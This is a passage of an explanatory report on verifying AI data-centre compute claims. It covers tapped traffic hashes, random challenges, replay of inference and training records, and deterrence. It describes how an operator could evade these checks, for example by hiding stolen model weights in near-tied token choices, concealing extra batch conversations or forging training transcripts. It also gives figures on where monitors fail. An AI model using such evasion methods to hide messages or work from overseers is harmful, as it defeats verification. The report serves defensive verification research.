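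The closest thing to a demonstration is a pilot that Amodo was building in the second half of 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says the pilot combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the algorithms have advanced considerably, but that Amodo rates physical security and the work on assuring that taps are correctly installed as "not on track".

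## What do the hashes prove?

Suppose the example site had a working Secure Gateway Device for all 30 days. At 150 frames per hash, the verifier now holds about 3.5 trillion hashes. The operator holds the traffic they were computed from, and nobody has opened any of it yet.

### An unopened hash

If the tap worked properly, a hash that arrived at noon on the 12th shows the verifier that some data had crossed the link by then. Stornetta (1992) and his co-authors explained the principle in an early paper on digital time-stamping. You can show that a document existed before a certain moment by causing an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. Here the event is the arrival of the hash, which each party times for itself.

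To present different data later, the operator would first have to find two files with the same hash, then send the incriminating one and keep the harmless one to show. Finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts with SHA-256. A million chips as fast as the Bitcoin-mining chip in the previous section would need about 54 billion years, unless somebody finds a mathematical shortcut. Experts quoted in COINTURK's *Uzmanlar, Bitcoin’in SHA256 güvenliği için hazırlık çağrısı yapıyor* still see a wide safety margin, but some want a replacement plan ready.

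The verifier learns nothing else from an unopened hash. Cankaya points out that even the type of data stays hidden, because the tap cuts up the traffic without regard to where files begin and end. The data could be a chatbot's answer or part of a model's weights, and the verifier can't tell which model produced it or how much computing it took.

A hashed answer may have taken no GPU time when it was sent. An operator with fake customers could compute one answer, send it 10,000 times and claim GPU time for every copy. Stornetta's paper explains that a document must reflect something nobody could have predicted before a certain moment to show that it was created after that moment. Cankaya suggests applying this idea by having the operator combine the model's intermediate results with random numbers from the verifier while the model is running.

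Hashing lets the parties preserve evidence now and evaluate it later. A power reading shows only how active a machine was, and a replay needs data that somebody has kept. Once the hashes are stored, the verifier can choose years later which records to open, and can test them with software that didn't exist when the operator sent the traffic. Cankaya counts this as an advantage for the verifier, because a cheat would have to guess what future software might detect.

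The operator could also try to stop a hash from reaching the verifier. Cankaya suggests having the taps sign summary values computed from many hashes, so that a missing hash would be detectable.

### Opening a record

The verifier needs some idea of which hashes belong together before it can choose well which hashes to challenge. The coarse manifest from the previous section would help, and the verifier doesn't have to believe its labels, because a challenge tests them. But the verifier must challenge hashes with every kind of label, because if it opened only those labeled as chatbot answers, a cheat would label everything suspicious as a file download.

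The operator should also send a hash of his full manifest before he learns what the verifier will challenge. Otherwise he could change his account of which model ran, and for how long, to fit the records under examination. *OVIG* (2026), which describes a way to audit AI training, likewise assumes that the provider finishes the work and posts its commitments before a random draw decides which parts to verify.

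A challenge in Cankaya's design goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes over a one-way link into an isolated facility at the data centre.
2. The operator supplies the raw records, the manifest entries and the details needed for a replay, such as software versions.
3. Computers belonging to each side hash the records again, compare the results with the original hashes, and reassemble the packets to see whether they fit the manifest.
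4. The computers replay the work and compare the output with the record.
5. They test whether the work was allowed.
6. They compare verdicts. If these agree, the facility releases the result to both parties. When there is no problem, this can be just the list of challenged hashes.

Cloud storage offers a precedent for the first half of this procedure. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues describe how a customer can check that an untrusted server still has a file by asking for proof about a few random blocks. The messages stay small however large the file is. But the check shows only that the server has the data, and the same is true of rehashing a record at the example site. The verifier needs the replay to learn what the GPUs did.

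| Result of a challenge | Possible explanation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The record is missing or gives a different hash | The operator lost, altered or withheld it | He fails the challenge |
| The replay gives a different output | The manifest is false, another workload ran, or there was a technical fault | An investigation |
| The two sides' computers disagree | One of them has a fault, or somebody has tampered with it | No result leaves the facility, and an investigation begins |
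| The replay matches, but the work breaks the rule | The operator recorded a forbidden job accurately | The released result can point to the hashes concerned |

A missing record is treated as a failure because the operator sees the challenge before answering it and could claim to have lost anything incriminating. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, addresses a similar problem in cryptographic protocols, where a cheater may stop responding if he dislikes what the other party has chosen to check. Their solution hides that choice from the cheater, which would be difficult here because the operator has to know which records to fetch.

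The month's plaintext fills about 3,700 disks. If one failed and an honest operator had no backup, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of 3,000 random challenges hit a record he had lost. He can protect himself by keeping a second copy, since disks are cheap at this scale.

The number of disagreements between the computers also needs a limit. The verifier's machine could be rigged to disagree, and the missing result would then carry one bit of secret information out of the facility. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

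### How many records to open

Let p be the share of records that are false. The chance that one randomly chosen record is true is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent choices all turn out true is (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

Chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier opens 300, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier finds a false one the other 95% of the time. Cankaya gives these values:

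| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Largest false share consistent with a clean audit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

For 95% confidence, the sample size needed is about 3 divided by p. The confidence figure means that if the false share had been larger than p, an audit like this would have found something at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that the operator is 95% likely to be honest.

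The formula doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. With 3,000 challenges, the verifier opens about one in 1.2 billion of the example site's records, and the same number of challenges would give an equally strong result at a site ten times larger. For the same reason, pollsters question about as many people in a large country as in a small one.

However, 0.1% is more computing at a larger site. Suppose the operator hides the training run of 10^25 FLOP from the earlier section by inventing inference records to fill the run's 6.9 million GPU-hours. That is almost 10% of the site's time, so 30 challenges would give a 95% chance of finding an invented record. If the verifier instead sampled from the 100 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by 2027, the same run would be 0.01% of the total, and the verifier would need about 31,000 challenges for the same chance of finding it.

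These figures assume that every record accounts for the same amount of GPU time. A cheat could put all the invented hours into one manifest entry for an enormous job, which a uniform random sample would almost certainly miss. So the verifier should sample records in proportion to the GPU-hours they claim, as financial auditors sometimes sample invoices in proportion to their value.

Smuggling out a finished model is much harder to catch by sampling. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, which would fill 4.7 million of the month's 3.5 trillion records if disguised as chatbot answers. An audit of 3,000 records would have a 0.4% chance of hitting one, and the verifier would have to challenge 2.2 million records for a 95% chance. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, but at that scale the amount of compute each replay takes matters a great deal.

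### When the formula fails

If the operator can predict which records the verifier will open, he can keep those accurate and falsify the rest. But he also worries that a verifier who can choose freely might target his most valuable secrets. The coin-flip protocol from the previous section could select most of the records at random, leaving the verifier a few challenges to use when, for example, a power meter raises an alarm.

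The choices also have to be independent. At the example site, 300 consecutive hashes cover about 0.2 milliseconds of traffic. If all the false records came from one seven-hour stretch, which is 1% of the month, a verifier who opened 300 consecutive hashes would have about a 1% chance of finding any of them. Choosing the 300 hashes independently would raise the chance to 95%.

The formula also assumes that replaying a false record always exposes it. If replay exposed only half of the false records, the verifier would need twice as many challenges. More challenges don't help if replay always misses a certain kind of falsehood. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes checks on AI workflows whose output varies from run to run. The challenger repeats a step several times and accepts the recorded output if the median difference is below a threshold. A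 false output that stays within the threshold can pass however often the challenger repeats the step.

Some steps in these workflows depend on live outside data, such as another service's response. The replay uses the recorded value, so it can confirm that the output is consistent with that value but not that the outside event happened. At the example site, the taps would at least have hashed the value as it entered.

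Other traffic, such as remote logins and the commands that coordinate the machines, has nothing to do with inference. Cankaya asks how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic an operator could realistically make reproducible. Nobody can recompute readings such as GPU temperatures, so Cankaya and colleagues would limit how much of that data may leave the building.

### Computation without traffic

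The formula applies only to false records. If the operator trains a model on 2,000 GPUs and keeps it on a disk inside the building, the job sends nothing across the tapped links. Every record of the site's inference can still be true, so p is zero and the operator passes any number of challenges.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their taps obstruct the export of results from hidden work but do not directly prevent the work itself. They argue that after enough successful challenges, the verifier can be confident that the prover had no time or spare capacity for anything else. But this follows only if the verified work fills nearly all of the site's capacity, and the operator's generated tokens accounted for just 15% of its peak.

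### Deterring a cheat

Even a perfect audit happens after the event, so it can only deter cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) formally models this situation. A covert adversary is willing to break the rules but would rather not be caught. Earlier work mostly dealt with adversaries who follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or who will break any rule regardless of the consequences.

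Aumann and Lindell measure the protection by a deterrence factor, ε. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability q, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × q. The adversary may still succeed, but this weaker guarantee allows much more efficient protocols.

Cankaya applies the idea to data centres. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 95% chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but with a 26% chance it has to be almost four times the gain. Repeated audits help the verifier because the cheat has to escape detection every time. If 0.1% of the records were false all year, monthly audits of 300 records each would have a 97% chance of finding at least one false record.

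But Cankaya warns that a state planning to cheat could build a copy of the monitoring system, practise in secret, and attack the real one only with methods that had worked reliably on the copy. It might also expect a decisive advantage from its hidden model and only a diplomatic protest if the audit exposed it.

An operator caught cheating may also keep what he gained. Aumann and Lindell compare this to letting a bank robber keep the money after his arrest, and the strictest version of their definition requires that a detected cheat learn nothing. An operator whose hidden training run is discovered three months later still has the model. A court could order him to delete it, but would struggle to prove that he had no other copy. The threat of detection is therefore more likely to deter a company with a regulator and a reputation to lose than a state that thinks it is in a race.

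### Faults and false alarms

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse only real cheats, because otherwise anyone it catches can blame a malfunction. They largely dismiss the excuse that a computer crashed, since a party can save its data to disk before sending each message. The same argument supports a strict rule on missing records, but it doesn't help when a record is intact and the replay gives a different output.

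GPUs occasionally produce wrong results without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Meta's rate, the example site would have about 20 cases a month.

How often these faults affect an audit depends on how quickly the operator notices them. Suppose each fault spoils everything one GPU produces. If the operator replaced each faulty GPU within a day, about 2% of audits with 3,000 challenges would include a spoiled record. If all 20 faulty GPUs kept running for the whole month, 45% would.

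Software errors could be more common. Suppose one honest record in 1,000 fails to replay. An audit of 3,000 records would then find three failures on average, or six if the operator had also falsified 0.1% of the records. If the verifier accuses only when it finds seven or more, it wrongly accuses an honest operator in 3% of audits and catches a cheating one in only 39%. To catch the cheating operator 95% of the time without raising the rate of false accusations, it would need about 18,000 challenges. An audit of 3,000 is realistic only if honest failures are much rarer than the cheating the verifier is looking for.

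The parties can also investigate individual failures. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used three million hours of simulation to study the errors that faults cause in a data-centre GPU, including which bits change and how the errors cluster. An investigator could compare a failed replay with these patterns and test the GPU involved. They could also check the rest of the record, since a brief fault might corrupt one token in an answer that is otherwise reproducible from the recorded text, while an invented answer would probably fail in many places.

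Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it. He also wants them to agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, partly because they are a political question. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation, but the verifier can't accept every excuse either, because the operator would then have little reason to fear an audit.

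A verifier who finds cheating may also have to convince a court or its allies. Damgård and colleagues design protocols that let the honest party produce a certificate of cheating that anyone can check. A signed hash and a record that doesn't match it would be similar evidence, but publishing the record could expose customers' conversations or the model itself. Cankaya's facility therefore includes a computer trusted by a third party, which can confirm the failure without the record leaving the building.

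## Can recorded inference be recomputed closely enough to confirm it?

When the verifier challenges a hash, the isolated facility reruns the recorded prompt and compares the new answer with the old one. The two answers may differ even when the record is accurate, so the verifier needs a way to tell such differences from those caused by a false record.

### Why one prompt can give two answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and separate software uses the scores to pick one token, partly at random. A common method, the Gumbel-Max trick, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate the same numbers.

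Rounding is harder to repeat. A GPU keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the machine rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the machine adds 0.8 to 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

A forward pass contains billions of additions, and the GPU splits long sums into parts that it computes simultaneously. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, the number of conversations the GPU is processing together. Someone who sends the same prompt twice will usually share the GPU with a different number of users each time. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified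 this varying load as the main reason AI services give inconsistent answers. The company ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token instead of choosing at random.

Most rounding errors are too small to change the chosen token, but an error can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. If "quickly" scores 2.30 and "slowly" scores 2.29, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different word.

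The verifier can keep one such reversal from spoiling the whole comparison by feeding the recorded answer back into the model. At each position, the verifier checks which token should have come next, given the tokens the operator recorded up to that point. The model can process all the positions in one pass, as it does with a prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues say in *DiFR* (2025) that this is often three to five times faster than generating the text.

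### What the operator has to record

Cankaya lists five things a verifier must know to reproduce the numbers inside a model exactly. To repeat the choice of tokens, the verifier also needs the text and the sampling details.

| Part of the raw record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | The model's input and the output to check |
| Sampling seed and settings | They determine the random numbers and which tokens the software may pick |
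| Exact weights, in the number format used | Shorter numbers give different results |
| GPU model | Each generation of chips adds and rounds in its own way |
| Software versions and any custom code | An update can change the order of additions |
| Division of work across GPUs | Splitting one layer between chips splits its sums |
| Batch size at every forward pass | It affects how the software divides each sum |

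Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per pass. If each GPU at the example site makes about 33 passes per second, two bytes per pass come to 6.7 MB per second for the whole site, less than 0.02% of the 40 GB per second that the answers take up. If a GPU processes some users' prompts in the same pass in which it generates text for others, the operator must also record which conversations were at which stage and how long they were.

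The operator writes these entries, so a replay has to test them too. How well it can do so depends on how much difference the verifier tolerates between the recorded and recomputed results.

### Accepting small differences

Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a test that measures how far each recorded token is from the one the verifier expected. Both sides use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers to the model's scores:

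Gap = total for the token the verifier expected − total for the token the operator returned

If the tokens match, the gap is zero. If the verifier expected "quickly", with a total of 2.30, and the operator returned "slowly", with a total of 2.29, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A returned token with a total of 0.50 would have a gap of 1.80, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

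Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights on 2,000 prompts. For each model they made one reference run, four honest runs with different GPUs or software, and four runs with a deliberate error. They report that more than 98% of tokens typically matched in honest runs, but only 95% matched when the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model ran in a different software package. They left that run out of their main baseline because it differed from the reference about as much as one of the runs with a deliberate error. A verifier therefore has to decide which differences to accept as honest before using the test.

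The table gives their results for this model, the hardest of the three. Each value covers only alarm thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, and ranges from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored conversation data cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
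| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Temperature controls how much the random numbers influence the choice. The test could detect the small temperature change when the verifier used the same kind of GPU and software as the provider.

Serving 4-bit weights is the most relevant error for compute accounting. An operator who declares 16-bit weights but serves a 4-bit version reads only a quarter as much weight data from memory for each token, and could use the time saved for a hidden job. If the operator did this all month, a verifier would notice after checking about 1,000 tokens.

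An operator who falsifies only a few records is harder to catch. Suppose the verifier opens 300 answers of 300 tokens each, and the operator used the 4-bit model for 1% of them. Averaging over all 90,000 tokens would hide the three false answers among the 297 honest ones. Testing each answer separately, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would flag about three honest answers along with the false ones. The sampling formula in the previous section assumes that replay gives a clear verdict on every record, but this test often needs several records to give a clear verdict.

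A large average gap also doesn't prove cheating. Karvonen and colleagues tried the test on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision model's, while three other companies' answers differed more. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of the difference. A verifier would need the record to include the template before drawing any conclusion.

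### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

The operator can make the test more sensitive by recording some activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. Two versions of a model may pick the same token even though their activations differ. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations into a short fingerprint. With this addition, four tokens were enough to identify the 4-bit version of the 30-billion-weight model.

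Open compute markets use a similar idea. Buyers there rent GPUs from strangers and have no company reputation to rely on. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each provider record the largest activations from the model's last layer, which rounding affects least. A second provider checks a random selection of the work, and the market rewards valid work and penalises invalid work. The resulting fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 4 PB for the example site's month. In tests on three models, the method made no errors in detecting a changed model, prompt or number format. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed thresholds miss subtler changes, including some reductions in precision.

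Neither kind of fingerprint can confirm that the model wrote the text. A dishonest operator could write any text, run the declared model over it once and record genuine activations. The seed links the text to the model, so it matters most when the operator may be hiding something in the text.

### Messages hidden in the wording

The Secure Gateway Device removes messages hidden in packet headers and timing, but it has to let the model's answers through. An operator could hide stolen weights or the results of a secret job in normal-looking answers by choosing between plausible tokens, such as "quickly" for 0 and "slowly" for 1.

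*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) calculates how much data a cheat could send this way without failing a replay. The method estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and the usual rounding errors. At each position, the cheat can send at most log₂(n) bits, where n is the number of tokens plausible enough for the verifier to accept. That is zero bits for one token, one bit for two and three bits for eight.

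The method also ranks each token by the model's raw score, before the random numbers are applied. It labels an unlikely token "suspicious" if the token is near the top of that ranking and "dangerous" if it is further down. With a cut-off at rank 8, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and up to 500 tokens per answer. For the 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the method left the cheat with less than 0.5% of the maximum capacity. The maximum is the number of bits needed to name any token in the vocabulary, which gives the remaining capacity per token:

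- Qwen3 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, and log₂(150,000) ≈ 17 bits.
- 0.5% of 17 bits = 0.085 bits, or about 0.1 bits per token.

Sending a given amount of data would therefore take at least 200 times as long. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Even so, at 0.1 bits per token, a site that generates 200 million tokens per second could leak 20 million bits per second. Their lower estimate is about 0.02 bits per token, because only about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token, usually two. The lower estimate assumes that the recipient doesn't know the seed and that the cheat can't search for prompts with more near-ties.

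The false-positive rate is less clear. It is below 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions. For honest answers of 500 tokens, the first figure means fewer than five false alarms per answer on average, and the second means one in every 20 answers. Even the lower rate is too high for a verifier who treats each flagged token as a violation.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, which Rinberg and colleagues had not prescribed. The rule wrongly flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a cheat who didn't know the seed, because those attacks used only high-ranking tokens.

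They then built a monitor that keeps a running score over many answers. The score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains a mismatch too large to be common in honest traffic, and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm on an honest server is at most 1%, however long it runs, if the prompts and software resemble those used for calibration. It detected the cheat without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

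The operator of the example site runs the sampling software, so he would know the seed and could restrict his messages to near-ties. On a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, the monitor caught such a cheat sending 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On the 30-billion-weight model, it had not caught one sending 0.030 bits per token after 250 answers, because that model's mismatches in honest runs were larger, which made the cheating harder to detect.

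The operator also must not choose the seed. If he could, he might try thousands of seeds and keep one whose correctly computed output spelled out his message, and the replay would still match perfectly. The two parties could prevent this by generating the seeds with the same coin-flip protocol that supplies random numbers for the packet headers.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from missing information. An NVIDIA GPU's matrix-multiplication circuits add numbers in small groups, in an order that the chip design fixes. Above that level, the software splits up each sum according to fixed rules, based mainly on the size of the task. A verifier who knows the chip, the software and the batch size can therefore repeat the additions in the same order.

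The exception is atomic addition, in which many parts of the chip add their results to the same place in memory as soon as they finish. The order of the additions then depends on tiny timing differences that nobody can reproduce. Cankaya found atomic addition only in certain code for models with integer weights, and other code for such models avoided it.

He ran models from five families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, in unmodified versions of two common software packages. When he kept every recorded condition the same, repeated runs gave identical results unless the software used atomic additions. A100 GPUs rented from two companies also gave identical results. Results differed between chip generations, but were the same on the H100 and H200, which are both Hopper chips. The number of other users in the batch affected an answer, but their words never did, so a verifier could fill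 their places with any text.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the GPU on an ordinary processor. It copies the order of the additions, the rounding at each step and even the GPU's slightly inaccurate shortcuts for some functions. For one of these functions, he recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input, which took a 4 GB table. He tested the program on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights:

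- For the feed-forward part of a layer, it matched every intermediate value on the A100, H100, L40 and L40S when the GPUs ran an open NVIDIA code library.
- For the attention part, which relates each token to earlier ones, it matched all 71 million values on the A100 with an input of 4,000 tokens.
- On the A100, it also matched a complete pass through all 36 layers.
- On the H100, it failed for some short inputs when NVIDIA's standard library switched to code that Cankaya had not modelled. With 100 tokens, 38% of the values from one step differed.

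This program could be especially useful between rival states, because the verifier can check an NVIDIA chip's work on processors it chose itself. The program is slower than a GPU, but the verifier only has to check a sample. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could check 3,200 conversations a day, each 6,000 tokens long, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If imitating the GPU makes the work ten times slower, it would take about 30.

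The example site might need more work per challenge, because one hash can cover tokens from 150 answers. If 3,000 challenges involved 450,000 conversations of that length, replaying them on the operator's model, which uses 50 billion weights per token, would take 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 190 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, compared with the site's 72 million GPU-hours. Even the slow program would need only about 64 server processors running for a month.

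#### Finding unreported work in a batch

Exact replay can also catch cheating that approximate replay misses. Suppose the operator reports a batch of 64 conversations but adds another 64 in which the model writes training material for its successor. The hardware reads the weights once for all 128, so the extra conversations may add little time. But they also change the order in which numbers are added, which leaves traces in the recorded answers.

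These traces are much smaller than the differences between chip generations. Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 without correcting for the hardware. Changing the format of the weights had an effect more than 20 times as large as the hardware difference, so it was easy to detect. He could not detect a change in batch size or in the number of GPUs sharing each layer. Even on the same kind of GPU, the fast method of processing the whole answer at once did not reveal the batch size used to generate it.

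A verifier who wants to check the batch size has to repeat the generation step by step, or imitate it. The recorded tokens are too coarse for this check because most of them stay the same when the rounding changes. The operator could instead save a hash of the numbers in the model's last layer at the end of the answer, since those numbers depend on all the previous calculations.

Some hidden conversations would still go unnoticed. Cankaya found that certain neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results. When the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the results.

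### Software that ignores the batch size

Another way to make replay exact is to change the operator's software so that it always adds numbers in the same order. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls a kernel batch-invariant if, on the same hardware and software, one user's result stays the same to the last bit whatever the size of the batch, its contents or the user's place in it.

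Thinking Machines Lab published a set of such kernels in 2025. They divide each sum in the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Zhu (2025) reports that the company's 1,000 runs of one prompt all gave the same answer with these kernels, compared with 80 different answers without them. According to Cankaya, the kernels reduced the amount of text generated per second by about 20%. If the example operator sells tokens at $2 per million and can sell all he produces, this reduction would cost him about $7 million a day.

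DeepSeek found a solution that slows its V4 models much less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that attention is difficult because a GPU normally spreads one long conversation over several of its processing units, which changes the order of the additions. DeepSeek wrote two kernels, one that keeps each conversation on a single unit and one that spreads the last few conversations over several units but adds in the same order as the first. It also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own. The company describes the slowdown in generating text as negligible and says its matrix code is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no overall percentage for the slowdown.

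DeepSeek had commercial reasons to do this, because reproducible results make errors easier to trace. Two widely used serving packages, vLLM and SGLang, now also have batch-invariant modes, and *Detent* (2026) describes a way to run them on several GPUs at close to normal speed. One set of kernels that *Detent* mentions gives the same output however many GPUs share a layer, so the operator would no longer need to record the number of GPUs for the replay.

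Because batch size doesn't affect these kernels' output, a verifier can't use the output to detect that the operator added 64 hidden conversations. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the verifier wants to check. But sensitive kernels might let a cheat send hidden messages by choosing batch sizes that tip near-ties the way he wants, then reporting those sizes truthfully. The parties would have to decide whether they were more worried about hidden conversations or hidden messages.

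Both exact methods have gaps. Cankaya tested only NVIDIA chips, and his imitation program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of their weights. Most leading models are of this type. Repeated runs of such models on real GPUs gave identical results, with one exception that he traced to atomic additions. Training adds further sources of variation. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. To make this checkable, the operator would have to record how the software arrived at each token, and the verifier would need both models.

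### What a verifier can conclude from a match

If a challenged record replays exactly, the verifier knows that this model, with this prompt and seed, gives this answer. A matching hash from the last layer also supports the operator's claims about the chips and software used. With approximate replay, the verifier can draw a similar conclusion about a large set of answers, but has less confidence in any single one.

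The replay doesn't show which machines did the original work, because any H100 or H200 running the same software would give the same bits. The operator could have the answers computed elsewhere and use his own GPUs for training. The taps would have to catch this, since the finished answers would enter the site before leaving it again.

A match also doesn't show what a GPU did between two forward passes or what GPUs that produced no records did, so the site's unused capacity is still unexplained.

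A match also doesn't show whether the work was allowed. If a prompt asks for 500 mathematics problems with worked solutions, the replay gives the same result whether a teacher requested them or the operator is collecting them to train its next model.

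## Can a training run be confirmed from its records?

Suppose the operator had declared one exception to his inference-only claim. For nine days mid-month, 20,000 of his GPUs trained the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections on 15 trillion tokens. By his account the run took 4.4 million GPU-hours, about 6% of the site's total, and he kept records of it.

A training run is harder to check than a chatbot's answers. A verifier can replay one answer without looking at any other, but replaying a training step requires the weights that the previous step produced. Each step also uses thousands of chips, which exchange gradients over the site's internal (east-west) links. Taps on the external (north-south) links might record the training data entering the site and the finished model leaving it, but they would not record the run itself.

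### The training transcript

To make the run repeatable, the operator has to keep:

- the initial weights, or the seed from which a public random-number generator produced them
- the training data, in the order in which the model read them
- the code, software versions and settings, including how the GPUs divided the work
- the seeds for random choices during training
- checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in the run

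Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this collection a training transcript. Each checkpoint has to include the weights and the two running averages that the training software usually keeps for each weight. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of the operator's model takes up 840 GB.

The operator commits to the transcript by sending hashes of it to the verifier. He can hash the first four items before training begins and each checkpoint as he saves it. For a large dataset he would use a Merkle tree, hashing the data in pieces and then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left. The verifier can later use that hash to check that a given batch belongs to the dataset without seeing the rest.

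### Snapshots from the chips

Since hashes don't show that a transcript is true, Shavit's framework, from which much of the later work starts, also takes evidence from the chips:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly stops the work, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and keeps a hash of them. If the operator knew the schedule, he could swap in false weights just in time.
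2. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
3. For each hash, the operator has to supply a transcript of a training run that produced those weights.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of it. But even a fragment can identify a run, because it contains millions of numbers and nobody would arrive at the same ones by chance.

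Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine, including for a case with the same number of chips and the same peak speed as the example site. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 771 inspections a year (about 64 a month) give a 90% chance of finding a chip that took part in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A run as small as GPT-3's, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would require about 24,300 inspections a year. If the site had only served the operator's model, every snapshot would match a fragment of that model, so a fragment of a half-trained model would be hard to explain.

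The firmware has to find the weights in memory, which is difficult because programs store them in different places. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He would therefore exempt some chips at first, and the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest.

The operator might also answer a snapshot with a false transcript. He could claim that the weights were random starting values and no training had happened yet, or present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. More elaborate forgeries remain possible. The operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than he used on the run. Shavit left finding a provably secure check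 as an open problem.

### Replaying a segment

Rerunning all of the operator's training would take another 4.4 million GPU-hours. The verifier can instead divide the run into segments between checkpoints and replay a random selection. For each selected segment, it loads the checkpoint at the start, runs the recorded code on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. A match confirms the segment regardless of what came before it. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so if the records of every segment are accurate, the record of the whole run is accurate.

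Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of 1,000 steps each, and 1% of the segments are false. The sampling rule for traffic records gives about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false segment. Only 258 are needed here because the total is small and the verifier never picks the same segment twice. Rerunning those segments would repeat 25.8% of the original computation, or 1.1 million GPU-hours, which would take 47 days on 1,000 GPUs.

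Shorter segments make the audit cheaper and the storage more expensive:

| Segments in the run | Segments to replay (1% false, 95% detection) | Share of the original compute | Checkpoint storage | Chance of catching a single false segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
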